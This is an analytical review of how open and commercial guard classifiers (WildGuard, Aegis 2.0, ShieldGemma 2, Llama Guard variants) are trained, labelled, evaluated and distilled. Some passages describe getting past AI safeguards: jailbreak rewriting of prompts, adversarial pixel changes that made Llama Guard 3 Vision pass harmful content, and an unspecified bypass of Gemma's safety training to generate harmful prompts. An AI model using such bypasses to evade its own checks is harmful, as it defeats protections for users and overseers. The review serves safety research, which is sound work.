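Meta's test scores can't show whether the labels improved, because the tests also changed. In 2024, Meta reported an F1 of 0.939 for Llama Guard 3 on English replies. In the figures published with Llama Guard 4, the same model has an F1 of about 0.53 on a newer internal test. The newer score weights every category equally, so failures in rare categories count for more, and the examples may be harder or labeled differently. Without the test sets, outsiders can't tell how much each difference contributed to the drop.

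Other developers can try Meta's labelling method, and the licence terms have become less restrictive. The Llama 3 licence of April 2024 prohibited using the model's output to improve any large language model except Llama 3 and its derivatives. The Llama 4 licence has no such ban, so a developer may train a guard on Llama 4's labels and distribute it, provided the guard's name begins with "Llama".

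## Open datasets behind academic guard models

Meta and Google have not released the training data for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. Academic teams mostly train on a small group of open datasets. Outsiders can check these datasets for wrong labels and repeated prompts, and trace where the examples came from. Many of the examples came from another dataset in the group.

### WildGuardMix

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI and its dataset, WildGuardMix. The training part, WildGuardTrain, has 48,783 prompts without replies and 37,976 prompts with replies.

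| Source of the prompts | Training examples |
|---|---|
| Generated, plainly worded | 31,523 |
| Generated, then rewritten as jailbreaks | 40,356 |
| Generated, for difficult replies | 3,501 |
| Real chats | 1,888 |
| Earlier datasets written by annotators | 9,491 |
| Total | 86,759 |

For the plain harmful prompts, the team listed narrow topics under 13 kinds of harm, and GPT-4 wrote requests about each topic. GPT-4 also wrote hard negatives based on the categories in XSTest. One such prompt asks for the social security number of Captain Ahab from *Moby Dick*.

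The jailbreaks use tactics from real users. OpenAI's moderation service flagged likely harmful messages in two public chat collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and GPT-4 identified the tactics in them. The team then rewrote generated prompts, both harmful and harmless, using two to seven randomly chosen tactics.

Eight models, including three uncensored Dolphin models, wrote most of the replies. Each prompt came with an added instruction to comply or refuse. GPT-4 wrote more replies of kinds that an early classifier had mislabeled, such as helpful answers that open with a warning.

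An example can have three labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The refusal label is separate because a harmless reply can still be a needless refusal. For example, if a user asks how to kill a Python process, a correct answer and a refusal are both harmless.

GPT-4 labelled the replies from the eight models, and the team recategorised those that did not match the instruction. People then labelled 500 examples as a check. GPT-4 agreed with the majority human label on 92 percent of labels for prompts, 95 percent for refusals and 82 percent for whether a reply was harmful.

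The test set, WildGuardTest, began with 1,725 generated exchanges, each labelled by three people. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several annotators, was 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.50 for reply harm and 0.72 for refusal. The team also ran GPT-4 on the test set and reviewed the labels that differed from GPT-4's.

To measure what each source contributed, the team removed one at a time and retrained the guard. These are F1 scores.

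| Training data | Prompts, public tests | Prompts, WildGuardTest | Replies, public tests | Replies, WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86.1 | 88.9 | 82.4 | 75.4 |
| Without generated jailbreaks | 84.6 | 84.4 | 78.6 | 73.9 |
| Without plain generated prompts | 83.6 | 89.8 | 81.3 | 75.5 |
| Without real chats | 83.9 | 88.7 | 81.9 | 76.5 |
| Without annotator-written prompts | 84.8 | 86.8 | 76.4 | 74.7 |

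Rao and colleagues' conclusion that every source is essential holds for the public tests, but removing the plain generated prompts or the real chats slightly improved some scores on WildGuardTest.

The real chats make up only 2 percent of the examples, yet removing them lowered F1 on ToxicChat by 10.3 points. Their labels came from OpenAI's moderation service, which had an F1 of 25.4 on ToxicChat. The guard may therefore have benefited more from seeing how real users write than from the accuracy of the labels.

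### Aegis 2.0

NVIDIA wanted a dataset that companies could use in commercial products. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aegis2.0* that GPT-4's part in WildGuardMix limits commercial use. They raise similar objections to BeaverTails and ToxicChat because of the models that wrote the replies. For Aegis 2.0, NVIDIA had its lawyers check the licences of the prompt sources and planned to release the dataset under a permissive licence.

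Aegis 2.0 has 34,248 examples, about half of them with replies. The prompts come from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a collection of jailbreaks, a test set called Do-Not-Answer, and AART. A language model writes AART's prompts, although Ghosh and colleagues contrast the "real-world" prompts in Aegis 2.0 with the synthetic ones in other datasets. Mistral 7B wrote most of the replies and complied with many harmful requests. Gemma 2 27B added 5,200 refusals.

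Twelve annotators made 86,736 judgments, with about 74 percent agreement. The paper reports at least three judgments per example, which would require at least 102,744 for the whole dataset, so people probably did not label the generated refusals.

The annotators judged each exchange as a whole, so the team derived separate labels for the prompt and the reply. If the majority called the exchange safe, the team labeled both parts safe. If the majority called it unsafe, the team labeled the prompt unsafe and had three language models vote on the reply. This rule can mislabel a harmless prompt. If somebody asks how to clean an oven and the assistant recommends a dangerous mixture of chemicals, the exchange is unsafe, so the question is labeled unsafe too.

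The models' votes improved the reply labels, since a refusal in an unsafe exchange would otherwise count as unsafe. In an ablation, the votes raised F1 on WildGuardTest's replies from 0.511 to 0.753. Licensing kept the team from using WildGuard directly, so it chose the voting models and their prompts by how closely they matched WildGuard's labels. WildGuard was trained on GPT-4's labels, so GPT-4 influenced Aegis 2.0 indirectly. Some of the improvement on WildGuardTest may reflect that link.

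### PolyGuard

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set of 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million of these are WildGuardTrain's 86,759 examples, each in 17 languages, so the dataset has far fewer distinct exchanges than examples. The other 0.43 million are real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Two open translation models, TowerInstruct-7B and NLLB-3.3B, translated the training data, and GPT-4o translated WildGuardTest.

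Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o sorted the English examples into harm categories. Llama 3.1 405B settled their disagreements, with WildGuardMix's labels as a further guide. It tended to add violations. The team then copied the labels, including any mistakes, to the translations. GPT-4o alone labelled the real conversations.

Human annotators checked 50 examples in each of 16 languages. Their majority labels for the English text and its translation nearly always matched, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94 (a chance-corrected measure on which 1 is perfect agreement). Each annotator judged both versions, which probably raised the alpha. Agreement between annotators was only 0.46, so translation seems to be a smaller problem than deciding what counts as harmful.

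The team also trained guards on each part of the data separately. These are results for the version built on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training data | Translated WildGuardTest (F1) | Multilingual safety tests (F1) | Patronus AI's tests (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations only | 84.95 | 74.56 | 79.79 |
| Real conversations only | 64.69 | 74.63 | 82.26 |
| Both | 83.79 | 74.88 | 81.27 |

The translations had a large advantage only on the test set that shares their English source. On the other two tests, the real conversations did as well or better with less than a third as many examples. A second model of similar size showed the same pattern, but the smallest model did better with the translations on all three tests. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so guards that flag more tend to score higher in the last column.

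Kumar and colleagues planned to release the data under ODC-BY, an open licence that requires attribution. A company using the data would still need to consider the limits on using GPT-4's output, which NVIDIA's team was trying to avoid.

### GuardReasoner

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) added written reasoning to 127,544 existing examples. About 68 percent come from WildGuardTrain and the rest from BeaverTails, the first Aegis dataset and ToxicChat. For each example, GPT-4o received the prompt, any reply and the existing labels, and wrote reasoning steps leading to those labels, 3.6 on average. The team then trained Llama models of three sizes to write both the reasoning and the verdict.

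A second stage used hard cases. The trained guard answered each training example several times, and an example counted as hard if some verdicts matched the label and others did not. Three more guards, trained on different subsets of the data, found further hard cases. For each one, the team paired a correct answer with an incorrect one and trained the guard with direct preference optimisation:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha \ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{P_\theta(\text{correct})}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct})} - \beta \ln \frac{P_\theta(\text{incorrect})}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{incorrect})}\right)$$

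*P*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the guard being trained assigns to an answer and its reasoning, and *P*<sub>ref</sub> is the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to them. The loss falls as the guard favours the correct answer more strongly than the reference model does. The constant β controls how strongly the loss ties the guard to the reference model. The weight α ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and is higher when more of the guard's answers were incorrect.

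The table gives F1 averaged over harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals.

| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTrain, labels only | 74.32 | 73.61 | 78.89 |
| All four datasets, labels only | 74.71 | 72.74 | 67.48 |
| All four datasets, with reasoning | 81.01 | 81.94 | 83.34 |
| With reasoning and hard cases | 81.98 | 82.61 | 84.04 |

For the largest model, reasoning seems to add almost 16 points over training on labels alone from the same four datasets. But the labels-only version had become much worse at recognising refusals, perhaps because the three added datasets are poor training data for that task. The gain is 4.5 points over training on WildGuardTrain's labels alone. The released WildGuard model, which doesn't reason, scored 81.96 on the same tests, a gap of about two points. The hard cases added between 0.7 and 1.0 points.

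Reasoning also makes each check slower. The largest guard generated an average of 260 tokens per query instead of 17, and the time per query on an H100 rose from 13.9 to 35.8 milliseconds. Training took about 30.5 GPU-hours instead of 21.3. Libra avoids most of the extra time per query by outputting its label first.

### Reasoning written to fit a wrong label

Liu and colleagues describe their source labels as human annotations, but GPT-4 labelled nearly all the replies in WildGuardTrain. In the audit, 18 percent of GPT-4's reply-harm labels differed from the human majority's. If that rate holds for all 35,642 exchanges written by the eight models, GPT-4o wrote reasoning for about 6,400 labels that human annotators would have rejected.

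Suppose the question about Captain Ahab's social security number had the label "harmful". GPT-4o, instructed to keep its reasoning consistent with that label, might write that such numbers are private, that criminals use them for identity theft and that the request is therefore harmful. The argument sounds sensible but leaves out that Ahab is fictional. A guard trained on it could learn to ignore whether the people in other prompts are fictional. The argument also gives the guard many more tokens to imitate than the label alone would.

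The hard-case stage can reinforce the mistake. If the guard sometimes correctly classifies the Ahab question as harmless, training treats that verdict as incorrect. The example gets more weight the more often the guard gives this verdict, but it is dropped if every answer contradicts the label.

*Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar method for WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, with a filter that removes reasoning that reveals the label was supplied. A fluent argument for a wrong label could still pass this filter. A stronger check would have a model label each example without seeing the supplied label, then have people review any disagreements.

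### GuardSet

GuardSet is a dataset for training a guard that gives advice instead of blocking. The guard labels the user's message and explains any concern, and the software adds the explanation to the message before the main model answers. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 55 public datasets for GuardSet's 200,314 training examples and 8,774 test examples.

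They converted the original labels to "harmful" or "harmless", and DeepSeek-R1 wrote an explanation for each. GPT-4o-mini then checked that the label and explanation agreed, but this check would miss a wrong label with a convincing explanation. Two people reviewed 128 examples and found at most one problem. Even if they had found none, the true error rate could be about 2 percent, or about 4,000 training examples.

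A guard could also do well in training by learning to recognise exam questions rather than harm, because two-thirds of the harmful examples come from one dataset, WildJailbreak, while many of the harmless ones are exam questions, mathematics problems and trivia. After the first stage of training, the guard correctly passed only 69 percent of harmless test messages. Adding seven unfamiliar harmless datasets in the next stage raised this to 87.5 percent, but the share of harmful messages judged correctly fell from 97.8 to 84.3 percent. After the categories were balanced, the guard judged 95.1 percent of harmless messages and 86.0 percent of harmful ones correctly.

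### Shared ancestry

| Dataset | Prompts | Replies | Labels and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | GPT-4, LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat, HH-RLHF and other annotator-written data | Eight models and GPT-4 | GPT-4, OpenAI's moderation service, earlier datasets; people for the test set |
| Aegis 2.0 | HH-RLHF, AART, Do-Not-Answer, a jailbreak collection | Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 27B | People; three models chosen to match WildGuard |
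| PolyGuard's training set | WildGuardMix in translation, LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat | Same sources as the prompts | WildGuardMix, Llama Guard 3, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B |
| GuardReasoner's training set | WildGuardMix, first Aegis dataset, BeaverTails, ToxicChat | Same sources as the prompts | Source labels; GPT-4o's reasoning |
| GuardSet | Over 55 datasets, including WildJailbreak, Aegis 2.0 and ToxicChat | None | Source labels; DeepSeek-R1's explanations |

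GuardReasoner's training set includes Anthropic's prompts through at least three datasets. WildGuardMix contains the Anthropic prompts that make up the first Aegis training set, GuardReasoner also includes that Aegis set directly, and BeaverTails draws on Anthropic's prompts too. The same prompt can therefore appear several times, possibly with conflicting labels.

Huang and colleagues kept training and test splits apart within each dataset, but a prompt can still be in one dataset's training split and another's test split. For example, they trained on Aegis 2.0 and tested on the first Aegis test set, and both versions of Aegis use HH-RLHF.

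Test sets can be too similar to the training data even when no prompt repeats. WildGuardTest comes from the same generation process as WildGuardTrain. The eight models that wrote WildGuardTrain's replies also answered XSTest's prompts for a reply benchmark. About 71 percent of GuardReasoner's test prompts come from datasets that also supplied its training data. The largest GuardReasoner beat Llama Guard 3 by 13 points on WildGuardTest prompts but scored 7.7 points lower than Llama Guard 3 on OpenAI's moderation set, which GuardReasoner was not trained on. Differences between the policies could explain part of the reversal.

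### Audits of labels and contamination

*CourtGuard* (2026) describes an audit of items that its guard flagged as harmful but the benchmark labelled harmless. The team changed a label only if three people all agreed with the guard's reasoning. The paper reports flip rates of 14.67 percent for BeaverTails and 14.44 percent for ToxicChat. These aren't estimates of the datasets' overall error rates, because the audit didn't check for harmless text labelled harmful.

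Liu and colleagues also had three people relabel test items that GuardReasoner had apparently got wrong. With the corrected labels, the largest GuardReasoner's F1 on prompts rose from 81.09 to 89.92, while Llama Guard 3's rose only from 68.47 to 69.37. The annotators saw GuardReasoner's explanations, which may have persuaded them, and label errors that lowered only other guards' scores stayed in the data.

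*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) introduces GuardZoo, a benchmark that combines 32,460 examples from nine datasets, including WildGuardMix, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and ToxicChat. Several language models checked the labels against one taxonomy, and people decided the disputed cases. The new labels make results easier to compare, but a guard trained on the source datasets may be tested on prompts from its own training data.

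Huang and colleagues also list 1,725 WildGuardTest items as harmless in GuardSet's test set, but that is the size of all of WildGuardTest, including its harmful prompts. This may only be a mistake in the paper's table, since WildGuard flagged just 8.3 percent of the GuardSet test items listed as harmless.

The evidence of contamination is weaker than the evidence of wrong labels. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a 57.2 percent drop in performance on newly written prompts and suggests that guards may have been trained on public benchmarks. Harder prompts could also explain the drop. Developers could test for contamination more directly by removing every training prompt that matches a test prompt, retraining the guard and comparing the scores.

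## Generated images for vision guard classifiers

The open datasets used to train academic guards mostly contain text, but users also send pictures to chatbots and ask image generators to make them. A vision guard classifies these pictures, alone or with the text around them. Developers can generate pictures to train it, but these may contain visual traces of the generator, and the classifier can learn to detect those traces instead of harmful content.

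### Harm in the picture, the words or both

A picture of extreme gore can violate a policy on its own, as does a written request for bomb-making instructions. In other cases, the harm depends on both the picture and the text. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who asks "how do I buy this" about a picture of several objects. If the picture shows a bicycle and a rifle, the guard can't tell which one the user wants. Meta's policy also treats identifying a real person from a picture as a possible privacy violation, so a harmless portrait and the question "What makes her famous?" can lead to an unsafe reply.

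*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) and *ShieldGemma 2* (Google, 2025) describe guards that judge a single image, so these guards can't detect harm that depends on the user's question. *ShieldGemma 2* also excludes pictures that become harmful only because of text printed over them. Llama Guard 3 Vision and the guard in *GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) judge the user's text and picture together, and also judge the reply.

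Image generators can leave visual traces that a classifier learns to detect instead of harmful content. If a developer generates all the violent training images and takes the harmless ones from a photo library, the classifier could label every training image correctly by recognising the generator's style. It would then allow real photographs of violence and block harmless generated images.

### How Google generated images for ShieldGemma 2

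Google released ShieldGemma 2 in 2025, with four billion parameters and three default policies: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and violence and gore. The team generated training images in five steps:

1. The team defines the task, including the policy, its exceptions and a few examples.
2. A generator builds trees of topics, contexts, demographic groups, regions and image styles. In the topic tree, "terrorism" branches into narrower subjects such as "arms and ammunition".
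3. The generator combines entries from the ends of the branches into an image request. Arms and ammunition, social media, Africa and pointillism produced a request for a pointillist painting of a man firing an AK-47 into a market in Marrakech.
4. Google's Imagen models draw about 10,000 pictures per policy, in various shapes and resolutions.
5. The team assesses the results, then adjusts the model settings, revises the trees or adds examples before generating more.

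The method resembles AART, which supplied most of the prompts for the first ShieldGemma, but adds image style. The new version was trained on labels from Gemini 2 Flash, whereas the first ShieldGemma had three human raters per example. Gemini received the policy and a few labelled examples, and broke each decision into smaller questions.

Labelling the finished picture matters because image generators often don't draw the harm that a prompt asks for. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) tested 9,000 adversarial prompts on a small image generator whose training data was 1.2 percent unsafe. LlavaGuard flagged only 22.8 percent of the resulting pictures. If its classifications were correct, labels copied from the prompts would have been wrong about three-quarters of the time. Imagen is a different model and may follow such prompts more or less closely.

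Google also added 120,000 real images from WebLI, a collection of about ten billion web images with captions. A text classifier scored the captions, and the team sampled from images whose captions had more than a 10 percent probability of violating a policy. This low threshold probably kept many harmless pictures on related subjects, which can serve as hard negatives. But filtering by caption would miss a violent photograph with a harmless caption.

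Adding real images weakens the visual shortcut but may not remove it. If half of the 30,000 generated images broke a policy but only 5 percent of the real ones did, a generated image would be ten times as likely to be unsafe as a real one, and the classifier could still use image style to guess the label. The paper doesn't report what share of each type was unsafe in the training data.

Another set of generated images targeted borderline cases. The team found image prompts that the first ShieldGemma misjudged, according to a much larger Gemini-based judge, and generated images from them. This method selects prompts whose text is hard to classify, but the images may be easier to judge because an ambiguous prompt can produce a plainly harmless image.

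Half of ShieldGemma 2's training examples have only "Yes" or "No" as the target answer. The other half have a label and a short reason, which another language model condensed from the longer reasoning behind the label.

### ShieldGemma 2's results

The table gives F1 scores, in percent, on about 500 generated images per category. All the models received Google's policies.

| Model | Sexually explicit | Dangerous | Violence |
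|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 88.6 | 93.7 | 85.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2 without borderline images | 88.6 | 91.3 | 82.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B, its starting model | 82.5 | 84.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.3 | 91.0 | 57.3 |
| LlavaGuard 7B | 80.0 | 85.8 | 57.0 |

The borderline images helped in two categories and made no difference in the third. But the test images came from Google's own generation pipeline, so these scores don't measure how well the guard handles real photographs.

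Google also tested ShieldGemma 2 on 603 real and generated images from *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), after relabelling them under its own policies. On sexually explicit images, ShieldGemma 2 had an F1 of 64.2, compared with 57.1 for GPT-4o mini. ShieldGemma 2 had scored 88.6 in that category on Google's own test. The drop could come from the real photographs, harder images or a smaller share of violations. Google did not report results for real and generated images separately.

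Few violations remained in the other two categories after relabelling, so the paper reports false-positive rates. ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged 4.1 percent of harmless images as violent, compared with 37.5 percent for GPT-4o mini. For dangerous content, ShieldGemma 2 had the higher false-positive rate, at 11.3 percent compared with 7.7 percent, but it caught every dangerous image, while GPT-4o mini caught 80 percent.

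### Llama Guard 3 Vision: generated replies about images

People wrote the prompts for Llama Guard 3 Vision and paired them with images. Chi and colleagues don't say where the images came from or whether a model generated any of them. Meta's Llama models wrote harmless replies and, when jailbroken, violating ones. People or Llama 3.1 405B labelled the examples.

Meta also attached dummy images to text examples from Llama Guard 3. The final data had 22,500 examples for prompt classification and 40,034 for response classification. Meta later reused the vision dataset for Llama Guard 4.

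These are the results on Meta's internal test, as published in November 2024.

| Model | Prompts: F1 | Prompts: false positives | Responses: F1 | Responses: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.733 | 5.2% | 0.938 | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.661 | 48.5% | 0.667 | 24.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.643 | 68.1% | 0.641 | 31.3% |

The comparison favours Meta's guard, which had been trained on the same taxonomy, while the OpenAI models received only a description of the categories. OpenAI's models also sometimes refused to classify an example, and Meta counted each refusal as "unsafe", which added a false positive whenever the example was harmless.

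Llama Guard 3 Vision missed about 38 percent of harmful prompts but only 8 percent of harmful replies. Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to ambiguous prompts, such as the question about buying "this". The reply often makes the meaning clear. The larger number of response examples may have helped too.

The guard may also be judging replies mostly from their text. In another test, the team made small changes to the pixels of images in 100 harmful conversations, calculated to make the guard answer "safe". The share of harmful prompts that passed rose from 21 to 70 percent, while the share of harmful replies that passed rose only from 6 to 22 percent. Relying on text helps protect the guard against doctored images, but it also makes a high score on replies weak evidence that the guard can recognise harm in a picture.

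Helff and colleagues tested it on images alone and found a recall of 0.56 percent, so it passed almost every unsafe image. Meta warns developers not to use it as an image classifier.

### Real images with generated explanations

LlavaGuard's training images are real. Helff and colleagues began with SMID, a research collection with many images of violence and hate but almost none of sexual content. They added images from Google and Bing searches until every category had at least 100. People labelled the images, and a model wrote a rationale for each label.

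The dataset has 5,466 examples, including copies with altered policies. In these copies, an unsafe image is relabeled safe if the new policy permits what it shows, as with Llama Guard's dropped categories. The seven-billion-parameter LlavaGuard had a balanced accuracy of 90.8 percent on 824 test examples, compared with 72.9 percent for GPT-4o. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe images.

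The team also ran LlavaGuard on 11,000 images from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, about 20 percent of which LlavaGuard flagged. People agreed with 88 percent of LlavaGuard's safety ratings in a sample from real and generated datasets, but Helff and colleagues don't give separate figures for each. They recommend adding synthetic images to the training data.

In Google's test on generated violence, LlavaGuard caught every violation, but only 39.8 percent of its flags were correct. GPT-4o mini had almost the same result, with 40.2 percent of its flags correct. The false flags are probably due to both models having a stricter standard for violence than Google's, rather than to LlavaGuard's lack of generated training images.

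GuardReasoner-VL has a more varied training set of 63,799 text examples, 13,267 images and 46,030 pairs of text and images. They come from existing datasets, including UnsafeBench and collections of hateful memes. As with the text-only GuardReasoner, GPT-4o wrote reasoning to fit the existing labels, including any that were wrong.

The seven-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 70.84 percent on images alone and 85.60 percent on prompts that combine text and images. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0.48 percent and 54.86 percent. The test images came from the same datasets as the training images, and Liu and colleagues don't report separate scores for real and generated images.

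To make harder examples, the team joined the text of two examples and merged their pictures. The result is labeled harmful if either original was harmful. This teaches the guard to find one harmful item among harmless ones, but the labeling rule can miss harm that arises only from the combination. Suppose one example shows a bicycle and asks "How do I buy this?", and another shows a rifle and asks about its history. The merged example could be a request to buy the rifle, but it would be labeled "harmless".

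### Moving between real and generated images

UnsafeBench gives the most direct evidence on transfer. Qu and colleagues collected real images from LAION-5B, a web dataset, and generated ones from Lexica, a gallery of AI images. Three of the researchers labelled the images, with moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47). Removing unclear images left 5,060 real and 5,086 generated ones. The F1 scores below are for classifiers whose training source Qu and colleagues could identify.

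| Classifier | Training images | Category | Real test images | Generated test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW_Detector | Real | Sexual | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Real | Sexual | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| Q16 | Real | Violence | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated | Sexual | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated | Violence | 0.247 | 0.533 |

Each classifier did better on the kind of image it was trained on. Differences between the two test sets could explain some of this, since GPT-4V, a general-purpose model, also scored lower on the generated images in both categories. But image difficulty can't easily explain why NSFW_Detector beat MultiHeaded on real sexual images and lost to it on generated ones. Q16, which was trained on real images, was an exception on "shocking" images, scoring 0.630 on real ones and 0.836 on generated ones.

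The classifiers trained on real images often missed nudity and violence in an artistic style, as well as generated pictures arranged in a grid. Qu and colleagues tested both features by taking real unsafe images that the classifiers had caught and either giving them an increasingly strong oil-painting style or rearranging them into grids of up to four by four. After they discarded altered images whose content had changed, 17 originals and 153 variants remained. The classifiers generally missed more variants as the style grew stronger or the grid larger. The sample is small, but the result suggests that developers could prepare a guard for some generated images by training it on altered real ones.

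The team then trained its own guard, PerspectiveVision, on both kinds of image. On five outside datasets, its average F1 was 0.836, compared with 0.830 for GPT-4V. Its lead was larger on the outside set of generated images, 0.675 to 0.577. Qu and colleagues credit the generated training images, but they didn't train a version without them for comparison.

The risk of training on generated images alone is clearer in object recognition. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on images from a Qwen generator was 97.9 percent accurate on new images from that generator but 9.9 percent accurate on real photographs. With images from the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, the figures were 79.6 and 45.5 percent. The same type of classifier trained on real photographs reached 73.0 percent when tested on them. A high score on generated test images can therefore hide poor accuracy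 on real ones. ShieldGemma 2 should lose much less accuracy because it starts from a pretrained vision-language model and also trains on real images.

Other researchers have had more success by making the generated images closer to real ones. *Your Image Generator Is Your New Private Dataset* (2025) reports that classifiers trained only on generated images matched, and sometimes beat, those trained on real ones. The method uses detailed captions and fine-tunes the image generator for the subject. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) proposes giving the generator a real training image along with the category name, because a name alone can be ambiguous. "Shooting", for example, might produce a basketball player. For a safety classifier, both methods would probably require some real harmful images, which developers often lack.

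Better images would still need reliable labels. Friedrich and colleagues trained another version of their image generator without any images that LlavaGuard had flagged as unsafe. They then had four guards, including LlavaGuard, Llama Guard 3 Vision and ShieldGemma 2, judge 10,000 of its pictures. Individual guards flagged between 9.2 and 19.3 percent of them. The guards differ in policy and strictness, so a developer who used one to label generated images would also adopt its policy.

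### Images that developers may not generate

Developers may not generate images of child sexual abuse, even to train a classifier that would block them. Friedrich and colleagues state that they "could not legally" train or evaluate on such material or on other illegal images, such as intimate images shared without consent.

These research teams leave out child sexual abuse material. Qu and colleagues report that UnsafeBench contains no such images, and their ethics board approved the labelling on the understanding that annotators would see nothing illegal to view or own. ShieldGemma 2 has no separate category for child sexual abuse, though its policy on sexually explicit content doesn't depend on age.

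Llama Guard 3 Vision has a category for child sexual exploitation, which covers replies that describe or encourage abuse. The guard's F1 score for classifying replies was lowest in this category, at 0.698, compared with 0.947 for sexual content. Chi and colleagues don't explain how they obtained examples for this category.

A guard trained on lawful images might learn to recognise sexual content and children separately, then flag a picture that contains both. None of these teams tested this. Friedrich and colleagues say that checking whether a generator produces illegal images would require a legally compliant test and review by qualified experts. Testing a guard on such images would presumably require the same.

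## Distilling large models' judgments into small classifiers

A guard model that reads every prompt and reply has to be fast and cheap to run, because each check adds delay and cost to an answer that a user is waiting for. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) aimed for its guard to finish nine calls in ten within 100 milliseconds. A guard that runs on a phone must also fit in its memory. *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) notes that phones at the time had 6 to 12 gigabytes, of which an app could usually use only a small part. Llama Guard 3 8B takes up about 15 gigabytes.

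Developers can instead run a large guard model once, to label training data, and train a small classifier on those labels. This is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". On texts unlike the training data, the student has to rely on its own understanding of language, which is usually weaker than the teacher's.

### Hard and soft labels

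The teacher can supply a yes-or-no verdict (a hard label) or the probability behind it (a soft label). A common loss combines the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) + \lambda\,\big[-c\ln q-(1-c)\ln(1-q)\big]$$

Here *p* is the teacher's probability that the item is harmful, *q* is the student's, and *c* is the hard label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. The second term is the cross-entropy, and the first is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

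$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

It is zero when the student's probability equals the teacher's, and it grows as they move apart.

Suppose a pupil asks the school's homework assistant for one sample paragraph to imitate. The teacher model gives a probability of 0.6 that the request is harmful, so the request's hard label is "harmful". These are the losses for three possible scores from the student model.

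| Student's probability | Divergence from 0.6 | Cross-entropy with "harmful" | Equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 1.18 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The cross-entropy falls as the student's score approaches 1, while the divergence is lowest at 0.6. An equal mix of the two losses is lowest at 0.8, halfway between the targets.

This request and one for a whole essay both have the hard label "harmful", but soft labels preserve the difference between them. The teacher model might score the essay request at 0.99. If a student model reproduced both scores, the school could set a threshold of 0.7 to allow the paragraph request and block the essay request. But the soft label doesn't show why the teacher model was unsure. The policy may be unclear, or the model may have misinterpreted the request.

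### HarmAug: generated prompts for a small student

Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 8B as the teacher and DeBERTa-v3-large, a text encoder with 435 million parameters, as the student. They thought WildGuardMix contained too few kinds of harmful prompts, so they had Gemma 1.1 2B, a small instruction-tuned model, write 100,000 more. Gemma refused most direct requests, but the team found a way around its safety training that raised the share of attempts without a refusal from 13 to 97 percent.

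For each prompt, one model wrote a refusal and another, fine-tuned on harmful examples, wrote a harmful reply. The teacher then labelled the prompt alone and with each reply. The table gives averages over four benchmarks.

| | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 0.708 | 0.772 |
| Student without generated data | 0.727 | 0.796 |
| Student with generated data | 0.736 | 0.836 |

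The student used at most 3.4 gigabytes of memory, compared with 28.8 for the teacher, and took a quarter of the time per token. Running the student on the WildGuardMix test set cost 2.2 cents, and running the teacher cost 8.3.

The student beat its teacher even without the generated data, but it had trained on WildGuardMix's own labels as well as the teacher's, and one of the four benchmarks is the WildGuardMix test set. The generated data helped mainly on the two benchmarks that contain only prompts, raising AUPRC from 0.787 to 0.879 on OpenAI's moderation set and from 0.684 to 0.755 on ToxicChat. AUPRC barely changed on the two benchmarks with replies. This fits the team's diagnosis that the original prompts lacked variety. When they grouped the prompts by similarity, adding the generated ones increased the number of clusters from 65 to 332.

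### Llama Guard on a phone

Meta's Llama Guard 3-1B has one billion parameters and takes up 2.8 gigabytes. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, describe a version compressed to 0.44 gigabytes. They started from the same pretrained model, pruned it from 16 layers to 12 by removing the layers that changed their input least, and narrowed the rest. They then quantised it, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, and trained it with the rounding in place so that it could adapt. Finally, they cut the output layer from 128,000 possible tokens to the 20 that a guard needs, such as "safe", "unsafe" and the category numbers.

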